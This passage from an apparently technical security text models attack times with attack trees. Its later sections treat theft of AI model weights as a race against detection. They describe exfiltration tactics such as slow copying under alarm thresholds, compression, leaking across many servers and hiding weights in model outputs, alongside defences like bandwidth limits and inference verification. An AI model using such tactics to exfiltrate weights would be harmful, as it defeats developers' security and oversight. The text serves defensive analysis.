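where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the mean times in the three situations. The probability of having a ready-made exploit is

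P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

Here v is the number of flaws on the computer, m is the number of exploits the attacker has (50 for a novice, 450 for an expert) and k is 9,447, the number of flaws then in a public database. The probability that the attacker can exploit none of the computer's flaws is u = (1 − a)^v, where a is the share of flaws that an attacker of this skill can exploit. For an expert, a is 1, so u is 0 and the first flaw tried always works.

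After a security upgrade, the most exposed component of the control system had 11 flaws. For an expert, this gives a P₁ of 0.41 and a mean of 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 5.8 = 3.8 days. Before the upgrade, the component had 19 flaws and the mean was 2.9 days. The upgrade removed 86% of the serious flaws in the whole system, but it delayed an expert by less than a day on average because so many flaws remained on the most likely route in.

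Some of the other results are wrong. The paper reports that a novice takes 55.5 days before the upgrade and 79.1 after it, but its stated inputs give about 34 and 51. Using 10% instead of the stated 15% for the share of flaws a novice can exploit, in part of the calculation, reproduces the reported results almost exactly.

The waiting time is also wrong. For an expert and a computer with no known flaws, the formula gives 21 days, which is 5.8 days plus half the mean interval of 30.42 days between discoveries. McQueen and colleagues halve the interval because they assume an attacker starts, on average, midway between two discoveries. But they also assume that discoveries arrive at a constant rate, which makes the wait memoryless. Its mean is therefore the full 30.42 days whenever the attacker starts, and the result should be 36 days.

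The 15% figure for novices comes from one expert, who judged that a novice could exploit 3 of 20 sampled flaws. Even if the expert was right about all 20, a sample this small is compatible with a true share from 3% to 38%. With the waiting time corrected, a novice's mean time against a computer with no known flaws could then range from about three months to more than two and a half years.

McQueen and colleagues say that they haven't validated the times, and that the formula wrongly assumes exploits are spread evenly over flaws. The times it gives, in days, are not measurements, but the formula is useful for showing which flaws are worth fixing.

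### Dwell time and breakout time

Security companies publish the largest collections of real timings, including dwell time, which is the time from an attacker's entry until someone detects the intrusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days for 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. Most of the organisations in those cases had fewer than 1,000 employees.

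Breakout time is the time from an attacker's first access until they move to another system in the same network. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average 65% faster than in 2024, which means it fell by about 40%, from roughly 48 minutes.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
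|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | Entry | Detection | Median 14 days |
| Dwell time (Sophos) | Entry | Detection | Median 3 days |
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Entry | Move to a second system | Mean 29 minutes |
| Time to the directory server (Sophos) | Entry | First attempt on the server that manages accounts | Median 3.4 hours |
| Time to data theft (Sophos) | Start of the attack | Data leaves the network | 79 hours |

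All three publishers sell protection against the attacks they time. Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, sells investigations, CrowdStrike sells a detection platform, and Sophos sells monitoring and emergency response. This gives each company a reason to lead with its most alarming figure, though it doesn't make the figures false. CrowdStrike's 27-second figure comes from a single intrusion among all those it observed in a year.

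The mix of customers also affects the results. Sophos' median dwell time was two days for clients whose networks it already monitored and five days for those who called for help after an incident, although the attackers may have been equally fast in both groups.

A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in speed. Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days mostly to the number of espionage cases and of North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days. The overall median would have risen even if criminals had behaved as they did the year before.

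For the same reason, a model needs separate distributions for patient and hurried attackers, not one exponential distribution with a median of 14 days. Under that single distribution, an intrusion would have about one chance in 280 million of lasting at least 393 days. That was the average for Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment.

Breakout time comes closest to a leaf duration, but it too is incomplete because it covers only intrusions in which the attacker moved to a second system. Some attackers no longer need to, so their attacks have no breakout time. For example, CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that took over an employee's account and stole data from online business software in under five minutes.

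Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in itself. The second group can then start whenever it likes, so the 22 seconds covers only the time it takes to gain access and excludes any wait before the damage begins.

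### From a published flaw to an attack

Exploitation time is how long it takes attackers to use a flaw after it becomes known. Published figures range from less than zero to almost a year.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about flaws, counts 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). Rapid7, another security company, measures the time until the US government adds a flaw to its list of flaws known to be exploited (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2026).

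| Company | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | Exploitation | Mean −7 days |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the flaw | First known exploitation | 29% on or before day zero |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing by the US government | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 |
| CrowdStrike | Release of public exploit code | Exploitation CrowdStrike observed | 88% within 48 hours |
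| Sophos | Patch or advisory | Attack on this particular victim | Median 322 days |

Kutscher takes the negative mean as a sign that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. They may, but the mean alone doesn't show it. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after their patches and one flaw 97 days before its patch, the mean is also −7 days. VulnCheck's 29% is better evidence of how common early exploitation is, although it covers only flaws known to have been exploited.

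Sophos and CrowdStrike both measured the time from public exploit code to the attack. Sophos found a median of 296.5 days, while CrowdStrike found that 88% of exploitation came within two days. The periods differ, since CrowdStrike's figure is for the first half of 2026. Sophos could also identify the flaw in only 52 cases, and about 35 of those involved the same flaw in SonicWall firewalls. Most importantly, Sophos timed attacks on organisations that had gone without the patch, sometimes for years, so its median reflects patching delays more than attackers' speed.

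An analyst should choose the figure that matches the leaf. CrowdStrike's or VulnCheck's data are a closer match for "a working exploit appears". If the leaf is "the attacker finds that our old firewall still has this flaw", nobody has to write an exploit, and the duration depends on when an attacker looks for it.

Rapid7's mean is a poor basis for an exponential leaf. An exponential distribution with a mean of 28.5 days puts 16% of cases in the first five days, but half of the cases in Rapid7's data fell in that period.

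### Intrusions that are missing or cut short

Incident data leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose the median dwell time of detected intrusions is 14 days, but one intrusion in five is never detected. Then only 40% of all intrusions are detected within 14 days, so the median for all intrusions is longer. Nobody knows the share of undetected intrusions, so there is no simple correction.

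Missing logs can also hide the beginning of an intrusion. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, and Sophos found firewalls that kept them for seven days or even 24 hours. If an attacker entered a year ago, the investigator may find no trace of the entry. Using the oldest surviving trace as the start would make the intrusion look much shorter than it was.

Response companies rarely handle attempts that fail at the first barrier, so their records can show how long successful entries took, but not how many attempts attackers needed or how often they gave up. Both are inputs to the shop thief model, where every action has a chance of failing.

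Another problem with using dwell time to measure attack time is that it ends at discovery. A spy who copies everything on the first day and goes unnoticed for 122 days has a dwell time of 122 days. Ransomware attackers often end the dwell time themselves by demanding money. Mandiant found that victims learned of the attack from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases. In Sophos' data, detection typically came 1.87 hours after the data was stolen. A defender who enters dwell time as the duration of a theft will usually overestimate that duration. Dwell time belongs on the defender's side of the model, as a rough guide to how long detection takes.

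Even an organisation that records every intrusion does not know how long the attacks it stopped would have taken. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the analyst knows only that each attack would have taken longer than the time observed. Suppose a company has recorded ten intrusions. In four of them the attacker reached the data, after 2, 3, 5 and 6 days. Defenders stopped the other six after 1, 2, 4, 4, 7 and 8 days.

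The four successes took four days on average. This underestimates the time attackers need, because slow attackers are more likely to be caught before they finish. If the duration is exponential, the best estimate of the rate is the number of successes divided by all the time that attackers spent in the network:

λ = 4 / (16 + 26) = 0.095 per day

The mean is 1/λ = 10.5 days, more than two and a half times the average of the successes.

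The Kaplan-Meier method gives an estimate without assuming an exponential distribution. At each success, it calculates the share of attackers still active who did not finish at that moment. Nine attackers were still active on day 2 and one finished, so the share is 8/9. Multiplying the shares for all four successes gives

8/9 × 6/7 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.38

An estimated 62% of attackers would finish within six days if nobody stopped them, compared with the exponential estimate of 44%. With only ten cases, a gap of this size is unsurprising.

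Both methods assume that an attacker's chance of being stopped does not depend on how close the attacker is to finishing. This is doubtful, because attackers are often easiest to detect near the end, when they collect and move large amounts of data. If each of the six stopped attackers was one day from success, the true mean is 48 / 10 = 4.8 days. The same records fit a mean of 10.5 days or 4.8 days, depending on why the defenders noticed the attacks. Investigators could narrow the range by recording which step each attacker had reached, which would also give times for single leaves.

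### Which steps AI makes faster

Companies disagree about how much AI has changed these times. CrowdStrike reports that attacks by groups that use AI rose 89% in 2025, and its press release links the shorter breakout times to AI. But the count can grow simply because more groups adopt AI, and CrowdStrike doesn't compare breakout times with and without it. Stolen passwords and other legitimate means of access can also make an intrusion faster.

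Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Sophos' responders verified one case of an attacker using generative AI, a fake video that the target reported before it did any harm. But Sophos says it is almost impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email, so one verified case is weak evidence that attackers rarely use AI. Both datasets end in 2025, and the models available to attackers have improved a great deal since.

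VulnCheck's more recent *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) covers 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, of which 14 showed signs of real exploitation. That is 1.3%, close to the 1.4% ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws in the same half-year, which suggests that flaws found with AI are no more likely than others to be used in attacks. These figures don't measure how much AI speeds up writing an exploit for a flaw that somebody else has published, where CrowdStrike expects the remaining time to shrink further.

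A single speed-up factor is too crude for an attack tree, because how much a leaf speeds up depends on whether its duration comes from work that software can do.

| Leaf | What mainly sets its duration | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for a published flaw | Analysis and programming | Much shorter |
| Search a computer for passwords | Reading files, writing scripts | Much shorter |
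| Get in by a phishing email | Writing it, then waiting for the victim | Shorter preparation, same wait |
| Get hired under a false identity | The employer's hiring process | More applications, similar wait |
| Recruit an existing employee | Contact and trust between people | Little change |
| Enter a building | Travel, guards, opening hours | Little change |

Some of these rows draw on specific cases. Mandiant investigated a theft in which malware used an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to find access tokens for software repositories. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that sped up password theft with AI-generated scripts, and North Korean operatives who used AI-generated identities to place more insiders. The entries on recruitment and physical access are judgements, because none of these companies measures how long those steps take.

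The steps AI can't speed up soon account for most of the attack's total time. In the home device tree, the attack takes 11.5 hours, ten of which are spent getting the credentials. If AI makes every other step ten times faster, the attack still takes 10.15 hours. If AI also makes getting the credentials ten times faster, the attack takes 1.15 hours. The first case applies to an attacker who waits for someone to answer an email, and the second may apply to one who guesses passwords by computer.

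AI agents can also remove the limit on the number of operators. An attacker who buys the credentials and gives each step to a separate agent needs 2.5 hours, compared with four hours for a lone operator, and doesn't have to hire anyone.

McQueen's formula shows a similar pattern for software flaws. If finding or writing an exploit takes one day instead of 5.8, the expert's mean time to compromise the component with 11 known flaws falls from 3.8 days to one. For a computer with no known flaws, it falls only from 36 days to 31, because most of that time is spent waiting for a new flaw. If AI also makes discovering flaws ten times faster, the 31 days fall to four. Fixing every known flaw would then delay the attacker by three days instead of a month.

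### Putting measured times into a tree

An analyst who has measured times can use a histogram of them, a list of durations with a probability for each, as the leaf, rather than fitting a phase-type distribution to them, as Arnold and colleagues do for their leaves. In *Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Pekergin, Tan and Fourneau (2016) compute the distribution at the root directly from such histograms.

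The gate rules for fixed durations apply to every pair of values from the two lists. Each pair's probability is the product of the two values' probabilities, so the steps must again be independent.

Take two steps from their example:

| Step X: duration | 2 | 5 | 8.5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

| Step Y: duration | 5 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 20 |
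|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

By time 7, X has finished with probability 0.45 and Y with probability 0.40, so an AND gate has finished with probability 0.18.

The lists grow with each gate. Two lists of five values give at most nine values under AND or OR, but up to 25 under SEQ. Ten steps in sequence with 50 values each could in theory give nearly 10¹⁷ values. The growth is much slower if all durations are whole hours, because many sums coincide, but real measurements are rarely all whole hours.

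Pekergin and colleagues therefore shorten a list whenever it exceeds a chosen size. Merging values would normally introduce an error of unknown direction, so they make two short lists. One moves probability only to earlier times and describes an attacker who is at least as fast as the original. The other moves it only to later times. For X, they use these:

| Faster than X | 2 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
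| Probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

| Slower than X | 4 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

By time 7, the faster list has finished with probability 0.90 and the slower one with probability 0.25. Multiplying each by Y's probability of 0.40 gives 0.36 and 0.10, and the true value of 0.18 lies between them.

This works for the whole tree because all three gates are monotone, meaning that a slower child can never make its parent finish earlier. The analyst can shorten the lists after every gate and carry the fast and slow versions up separately, and the true distribution will still lie between the two at the root.

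Pekergin and colleagues applied the method to the stolen exam tree after converting its exponential and Erlang leaves into histograms. With at most 50 values per list, the probability of a theft within 12 hours lies between 0.57 and 0.76. With 200 values, it lies between 0.606 and 0.677. Only the second range is narrow enough to show the school that the risk is below 70%.

These bounds cover only the error from shortening the lists. Errors in the measurements are often larger. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality from the section on simulation also applies to measured times if they are a random sample. With 50 measured intrusions, we can be 95% confident that the true probability of finishing by any given time is within 19 percentage points of the measured one.

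If X and Y were each estimated from 50 intrusions, the probability of finishing by time 7 could be between 0.26 and 0.64 for X and between 0.21 and 0.59 for Y. For the AND gate, the range is then 0.05 to 0.38, which is wider than the range from cutting X to three values. More computing power can't narrow this range, but an analyst can still carry the uncertainty through the tree with the same method, by giving each leaf a fast and a slow histogram that allow for the sampling error.

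The slow and fast histograms can also account for censored records. In the ten-intrusion example, the Kaplan-Meier estimate leaves a probability of 0.38 after day six, and the last observation ends on day eight. The slow histogram can place this remainder at "never", and the fast one can place it at day eight, which assumes that every remaining attacker would have finished when the records end. The true duration probably lies in between, but the analyst can build both histograms without inventing an unobserved tail.

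## Theft of model weights: whether detection and response come first

A theft of model weights succeeds if the thief finishes copying them before the defender intervenes, so a developer that can reliably stop a thief early doesn't need to know how long the whole theft would have taken. Statisticians call this competing risks, where several events could happen but only the first one counts. An attack tree gives the distribution of the attack time, which the analyst has to compare with the distribution of the time the defender needs to detect and respond.

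A small attack tree for the theft of an AI model's weights has one SEQ gate and three leaves. The thief gains a foothold in the developer's network, then reaches the server that stores the weights, and then copies the file out.

### The chance that the thief finishes first

Let T be the time the attack takes and D the time until the defender has noticed the thief and cut off access, both counted from the start of the attack. The thief succeeds if T is less than D. Suppose that D is exponential with rate μ and independent of T. An attack that takes exactly t days then finishes undisturbed with probability e^(−μt). Averaging over all possible attack times gives

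P(theft) = E[e^(−μT)]

If the attack is a single exponential step with rate λ, this is λ / (λ + μ). If the attack has several independent steps in sequence, the analyst computes this value for each step and multiplies the results.

Suppose that the attack takes ten days on average and the defender also needs ten days on average.

| Attack time | Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential step | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) | 0.50 |
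| Five equal exponential steps | (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1))⁵ | 0.40 |
| Exactly ten days | e^(−1) | 0.37 |

All three rows have the same averages, so an analyst who compares only averages would call each race even. The thief does better when the attack time varies more, because e^(−μt) falls steeply at first and then flattens. Finishing five days early therefore helps the thief more than finishing five days late hurts. If half the thieves need one day on average and the other half need 19, the overall mean is still ten days, but the chance of theft rises to 0.63. A fixed duration gives the lowest chance of theft for a given mean, so a defender who enters the average attack time as a fixed number underestimates the risk.

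For an attack time with a phase-type distribution, the analyst can get the chance of theft from the matrix A and the starting probabilities α that describe its chain:

P(theft) = α (μI − A)⁻¹ (−A**1**)

The column −A**1** contains the rate at which each phase jumps to the final state, so α exp(At)(−A**1**) is the density of the attack time. Multiplying this density by e^(−μt) and integrating over all t gives the formula. This is equivalent to adding a second exit from every phase, at rate μ, to a state where the defender has won.

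Take a mean of four days for the foothold and six days for reaching the store, and leave out the copying for now. Then

A = [ −0.25, 0.25 ; 0, −0.167 ]

and α = (1, 0). With μ = 0.1 per day, the formula gives 0.714 × 0.625 = 0.446. The two factors are the chances of getting through each step undisturbed.

The defender is unlikely to be equally likely to notice every step, so the analyst replaces μI with a diagonal matrix with a separate detection rate for each phase. A constant rate within a phase is still a strong assumption, because an intruder who deliberately stays idle gives the defender little to notice.

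### How long the copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Suppose the thief has reached the stored weights, and the time to detect the copying and cut it off is exponentially distributed with a mean of one day. The last column of the table also includes the two earlier steps, using the ten-day detection time.

| Connection speed | Time to copy 1 TB | Chance of an undisturbed copy | Chance for the whole theft |
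|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |

Slowing the connection from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s reduces the chance of an undisturbed copy by a bit more than half. Slowing it tenfold again, to 10 Mbit/s, reduces the chance by a factor of about 4,000. Modelling the copy time at 10 Mbit/s as an exponential leaf with a mean of 9.3 days would understate this second drop, because it would give the thief a chance of 0.10 instead of 0.0001.

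For a file of S bytes, a connection of b bits per second and a mean response time of R seconds, the chance of an undisturbed copy is

P(copy) = e^(−8S / (bR))

Halving the bandwidth therefore has the same effect as halving the response time. To keep the chance below 1%, the copy must take at least 4.6 times as long as the mean response. For one terabyte and a mean response time of one day, the bandwidth limit is about 20 Mbit/s. A defender who responds within an hour on average can allow 480 Mbit/s.

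The size of a leading model's file is uncertain. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) wrote that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The first figure dates from 2024 and the second is calibrated to GPT-4, a model from 2023, so neither describes the models of late 2026. A developer can put its own file size into the formula.

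A low limit on outgoing traffic is easy to impose on a server that sends little, but harder where customers use the model, because its answers have to reach them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, say this traffic is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, legitimate traffic averages 93 Mbit/s. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy out a one-terabyte model every day.

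*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) starts from the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Since text is generally easier to compress than weights, the developer can compress the answers before they leave and lower the limit on outgoing data without turning customers away. The paper also suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The strongest model would only answer short questions from a weaker one, which would write the full text for the customer.

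### Thefts that nobody notices

So far the model assumes that the defender notices every theft if it lasts long enough. Suppose instead that nobody ever notices a share q of thefts, perhaps because the thief uses a route that nobody monitors. The chance of an undisturbed copy lasting c days is then

P(copy) = q + (1 − q) e^(−μc)

With q = 0.05 and a mean response time of one day for the other thefts, the chance is 0.92 at 1 Gbit/s, 0.43 at 100 Mbit/s, 0.0501 at 10 Mbit/s and 0.05 at 1 Mbit/s, where the copy takes three months. The chance never falls below q, however slow the connection, as long as the thief can wait for the copy to finish.

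At 10 Mbit/s, a further tenfold cut in bandwidth therefore reduces the risk by less than 0.0001, while monitoring that halves q reduces it by 0.025. The defender can't tell from its records which situation applies, because they include only the thefts that somebody noticed. Those thefts took a day on average to stop, but the mean time to stop a theft is infinite when unnoticed ones are included.

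If a theft is under way, the longer it goes without an alarm, the less likely it also becomes that one will ever come. About half of the thefts still running after three days will never be noticed, compared with one in 20 at the start. Waiting longer for the same alarms is then of little use, and the defender would do better to look for the thief in another way.

The floor at q disappears if copying is so slow that the weights lose their value before it finishes. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. It calls for hardware that limits the outgoing data rate so strictly that it prevents the theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". This is a much more demanding target than giving the defender time to react. A limit of 10 Mbit/s is very effective against a thief whom the defender would notice within a day, but it only delays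 an unnoticed thief by nine days.

Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by speed in a similar way. Some finish before people can intervene. Others take days or weeks, which gives a response team a chance to stop them. The slowest take months or years, and by the end the stolen model may be worth little. Their method is meant to slow hidden thefts so that they take months or years.

The defense targets a thief who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to customers. The developer records every answer along with the random seed used to generate it. A separate, trusted server then regenerates a random sample of the answers with the same model and seeds. The results should match except for small numerical differences between runs, so a thief can hide very little data without risking an alarm.

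For a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this extends the copying time from about one day to more than 200. (They print "1000Gb", but the result fits only gigabytes.) The thief stays below the level that sets off this alarm, so the delay helps by allowing more time in which something else may expose the theft. If the developer discovers a compromised server by other means after 30 days on average, the chance that the thief finishes copying undisturbed falls from 0.97 to about 0.001. If the developer has no other means, the thief still finishes after 200 days.

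These figures come from experiments with open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. They also depend on the verification server being honest and on the thief having no other way to send data.

### Faster copies are easier to notice

The formulas above use the same detection rate for fast and slow copies. In practice, a sudden rise in outgoing traffic is one of the clearest signs of theft. Suppose that the detection rate is proportional to the speed of the copy, so that μ = kb for some constant k. The copy takes 8S/b seconds, and the chance that it finishes undisturbed is

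e^(−kb × 8S/b) = e^(−8kS)

If the detection rate is proportional to the copying speed, the chance of being caught depends only on the amount of data. A thief who copies ten times faster is exposed for a tenth of the time, but at ten times the risk per hour. If the detection rate rises more steeply than the speed, as it does when an alarm goes off above a certain traffic level, the thief does better by copying slowly, and if it rises less steeply, by copying fast.

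A developer can't tell which of these applies from a bandwidth figure alone, but it can find out by running mock thefts at several speeds and recording how long its staff take to notice each one. Several tests at a slow speed would also give a rough estimate of q, although 20 tests without a miss would still be compatible with a q of up to about 14%.

### Detection, decision and cut-off

The response window runs from the first moment a defender could notice an attack to the last moment when stopping it would still prevent the loss. For stolen weights, it ends when the thief has copied enough of the file for a useful model. Within this window, someone has to notice the theft, decide that it is real and serious enough to act on, and cut the connection.

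Modelling these three tasks with a single exponential response time gives the defender some chance of reacting almost at once, which is unrealistic if a person has to wake up, read the logs and get permission to interrupt a service. Suppose instead that the detection time is exponential with a mean of 12 hours, the decision always takes 10 hours, and the cut-off always takes 2. The mean total is still one day, but the theft now succeeds unless the alarm comes at least 12 hours before the copying finishes.

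| Change to the response | Chance of success, 2.2-hour copy | Chance of success, 22-hour copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Detection takes 6 hours on average | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Decision takes 1 hour | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Every alarm cuts the connection at once | 0.83 | 0.16 |

A faster detector and a faster decision help about equally against the 22-hour copy, but neither helps against the 2.2-hour copy, because the decision and the cut-off together still take longer than the copy does. Even a perfect detector would not help there unless it could also close the connection. The model with a single exponential response gave a 0.91 probability that the 2.2-hour copy would finish, which implies a 9% chance of stopping it, although these staff can never stop it in time.

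If cut-off is automatic, every false alarm interrupts the service. How often this happens can be hard to find out. Rinberg and colleagues give their detector's false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in the abstract, but as 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower, later in the paper. In their design, a security team reviews significant discrepancies before anyone acts, so the number of false alarms also affects how long the decision takes.

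### A countermeasure tree for a malicious insider

The 2015 insider tree by Kumar and colleagues has two countermeasures, each with a detection step and a mitigation step. One counts password attempts and then asks for an administrator's PIN. The other detects a virus and starts to remove it.

They first varied the success probability of the leaves without modelling time. Detection lowered the insider's chance of reaching the goal when mitigation always worked, but part of this benefit disappeared when mitigation could also fail. They then added time and compared leaf probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The countermeasures delayed the insider noticeably, but the insider's probability of success still rose towards 1 over time in every case.

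In a race, the curve would level off below 1, because a thief who loses cannot try again. Suppose that an insider's step, the detection and the mitigation all have the same exponential rate. The defender wins only if both defensive steps finish before the insider's. By the earlier formula, with the roles reversed, the chance of this is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the insider's chance of success levels off at 75%. If detection alone were enough to stop the attack, it would level off at 50%.

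Which version is right depends on what mitigation does. Asking for a PIN blocks one attempt, but the insider can try something else the next day, so it only delays the attack. Dismissing the insider and cancelling every account ends it. For weights, cutting one connection may only delay the thief, who can resume the copy later from where it stopped. The calculations in this section assume that the cut-off is final, and are too optimistic if it isn't.

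The insider tree also has a branch for getting data out, with leaves such as email, file transfer and copying to a USB drive. Kumar and colleagues place neither of their countermeasures on this branch, although it is the last chance to stop a thief who already has permission to read the data.

### Smaller files and other exits

The transfer times assume that the thief needs every byte and has one connection. Both assumptions favour the defender.

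Brown and colleagues report that compression could shorten the theft of a large model from months to days, if the thief is willing to restore the model afterwards. They calculate the chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection per day and T is the number of days. This is the formula e^(−μT) with time counted in whole days. They set p at 0.1% because they assume attackers would adjust their activity to keep detection unlikely.

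If the daily chance of detection, p, is 0.1%, a 100-day theft succeeds 90% of the time and a 10-day theft 99% of the time, so a smaller file makes little difference. If p is 10%, the 100-day theft succeeds 0.003% of the time and the 10-day theft 35% of the time. Compression therefore helps the thief most against a defender with fairly good detection, who would otherwise be safe. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't raise the detection rate when the thief becomes more active.

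A thief may also settle for part of the model. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will take only four bits per parameter, and warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink the one-terabyte model to 125 gigabytes. Copying that over the 10 Mbit/s connection takes 28 hours instead of nine days, and the chance of success rises from 0.0001 to 0.31. RAND recommends setting limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller.

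Using several connections shortens the theft, just as a smaller file would. With ten links, each limited to 10 Mbit/s, the thief finishes in 22 hours and has a 0.40 chance of success. Rinberg and colleagues mention the extreme case of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If the weights total a terabyte, each server leaks 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds at 10 Mbit/s. A limit must therefore apply to the combined rate of all connections.

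These calculations don't cover a thief who carries the weights out of the building. Copying the weights to a portable drive creates no outgoing network traffic, and defenders can respond only until the drive leaves the building. In the attack tree, physical removal and network copying are children of the same OR gate. If physical removal succeeds in 10% of attempts, limiting bandwidth cannot reduce the thief's overall chance of success below 10%. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues model physical theft.

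Copies of the weights outside the protected store add branches to the attack tree. Thiergart said in a talk called *Security* that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. Large file size also protects only the weights. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember. A later RAND report deals separately with the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain.

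### Published limits on outgoing data

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The levels draw on interviews with 32 experts, and the study lists 38 ways to attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, and one at SL2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets. From SL3 up, the recommendations include example limits on outgoing data.

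| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Less than 1% of the weights' size a year, for one type of research access | Over 100 years | Over 10 years |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | 5% a year over all network connections | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 50 GB a month from an isolated network, including physical media | 20 months | 2 months |

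The last column applies RAND's advice about the effective size of the file. At SL4, a thief could then have a useful copy after two years. That is much too slow for a thief whom the defender would notice within weeks. If the thief goes unnoticed, whether two years is a long enough delay depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated. RAND says setting the threshold accurately requires more research.

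SL5 appears to have the weakest limit because it is a fixed amount, but for a 12-terabyte file it would equal SL4's 5% a year. SL5 also keeps the SL4 limit on network connections and requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

Some of RAND's numbers for SL3 are inconsistent. One example limits a server to 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is well below 1% of a terabyte. But RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher and up to 50 accounts. A single researcher could then take out 12 gigabytes a year, which is more than 1%, and a thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes. A developer that copied this quota and number of accounts would have a limit 60 times looser than it intended.

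Thiergart and colleagues wrote their 2026 draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The attacker in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in isolated enclaves, each within a single building. Each organisation is to choose its own bandwidth limit, one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales".

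Any transfer above the limit has to go on encrypted physical media. This protects the network branch of the tree but adds new leaves, since people have to carry the media and hold the keys. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Their acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though this doesn't imply endorsement.

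Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the systems where its weights are stored. They were among more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights. The full set was aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

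Anthropic's reasoning matches the competing-risks model. Because the weights are large, stealing them causes unusual traffic, which the company can block once it notices. It expected its rate limits to become low enough over time that copying the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. This amounts to predicting that e^(−μc) will be small, but outsiders can't check the prediction because the announcement gives neither the rate limit nor the response time.

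Anthropic has since changed its general safety commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review.

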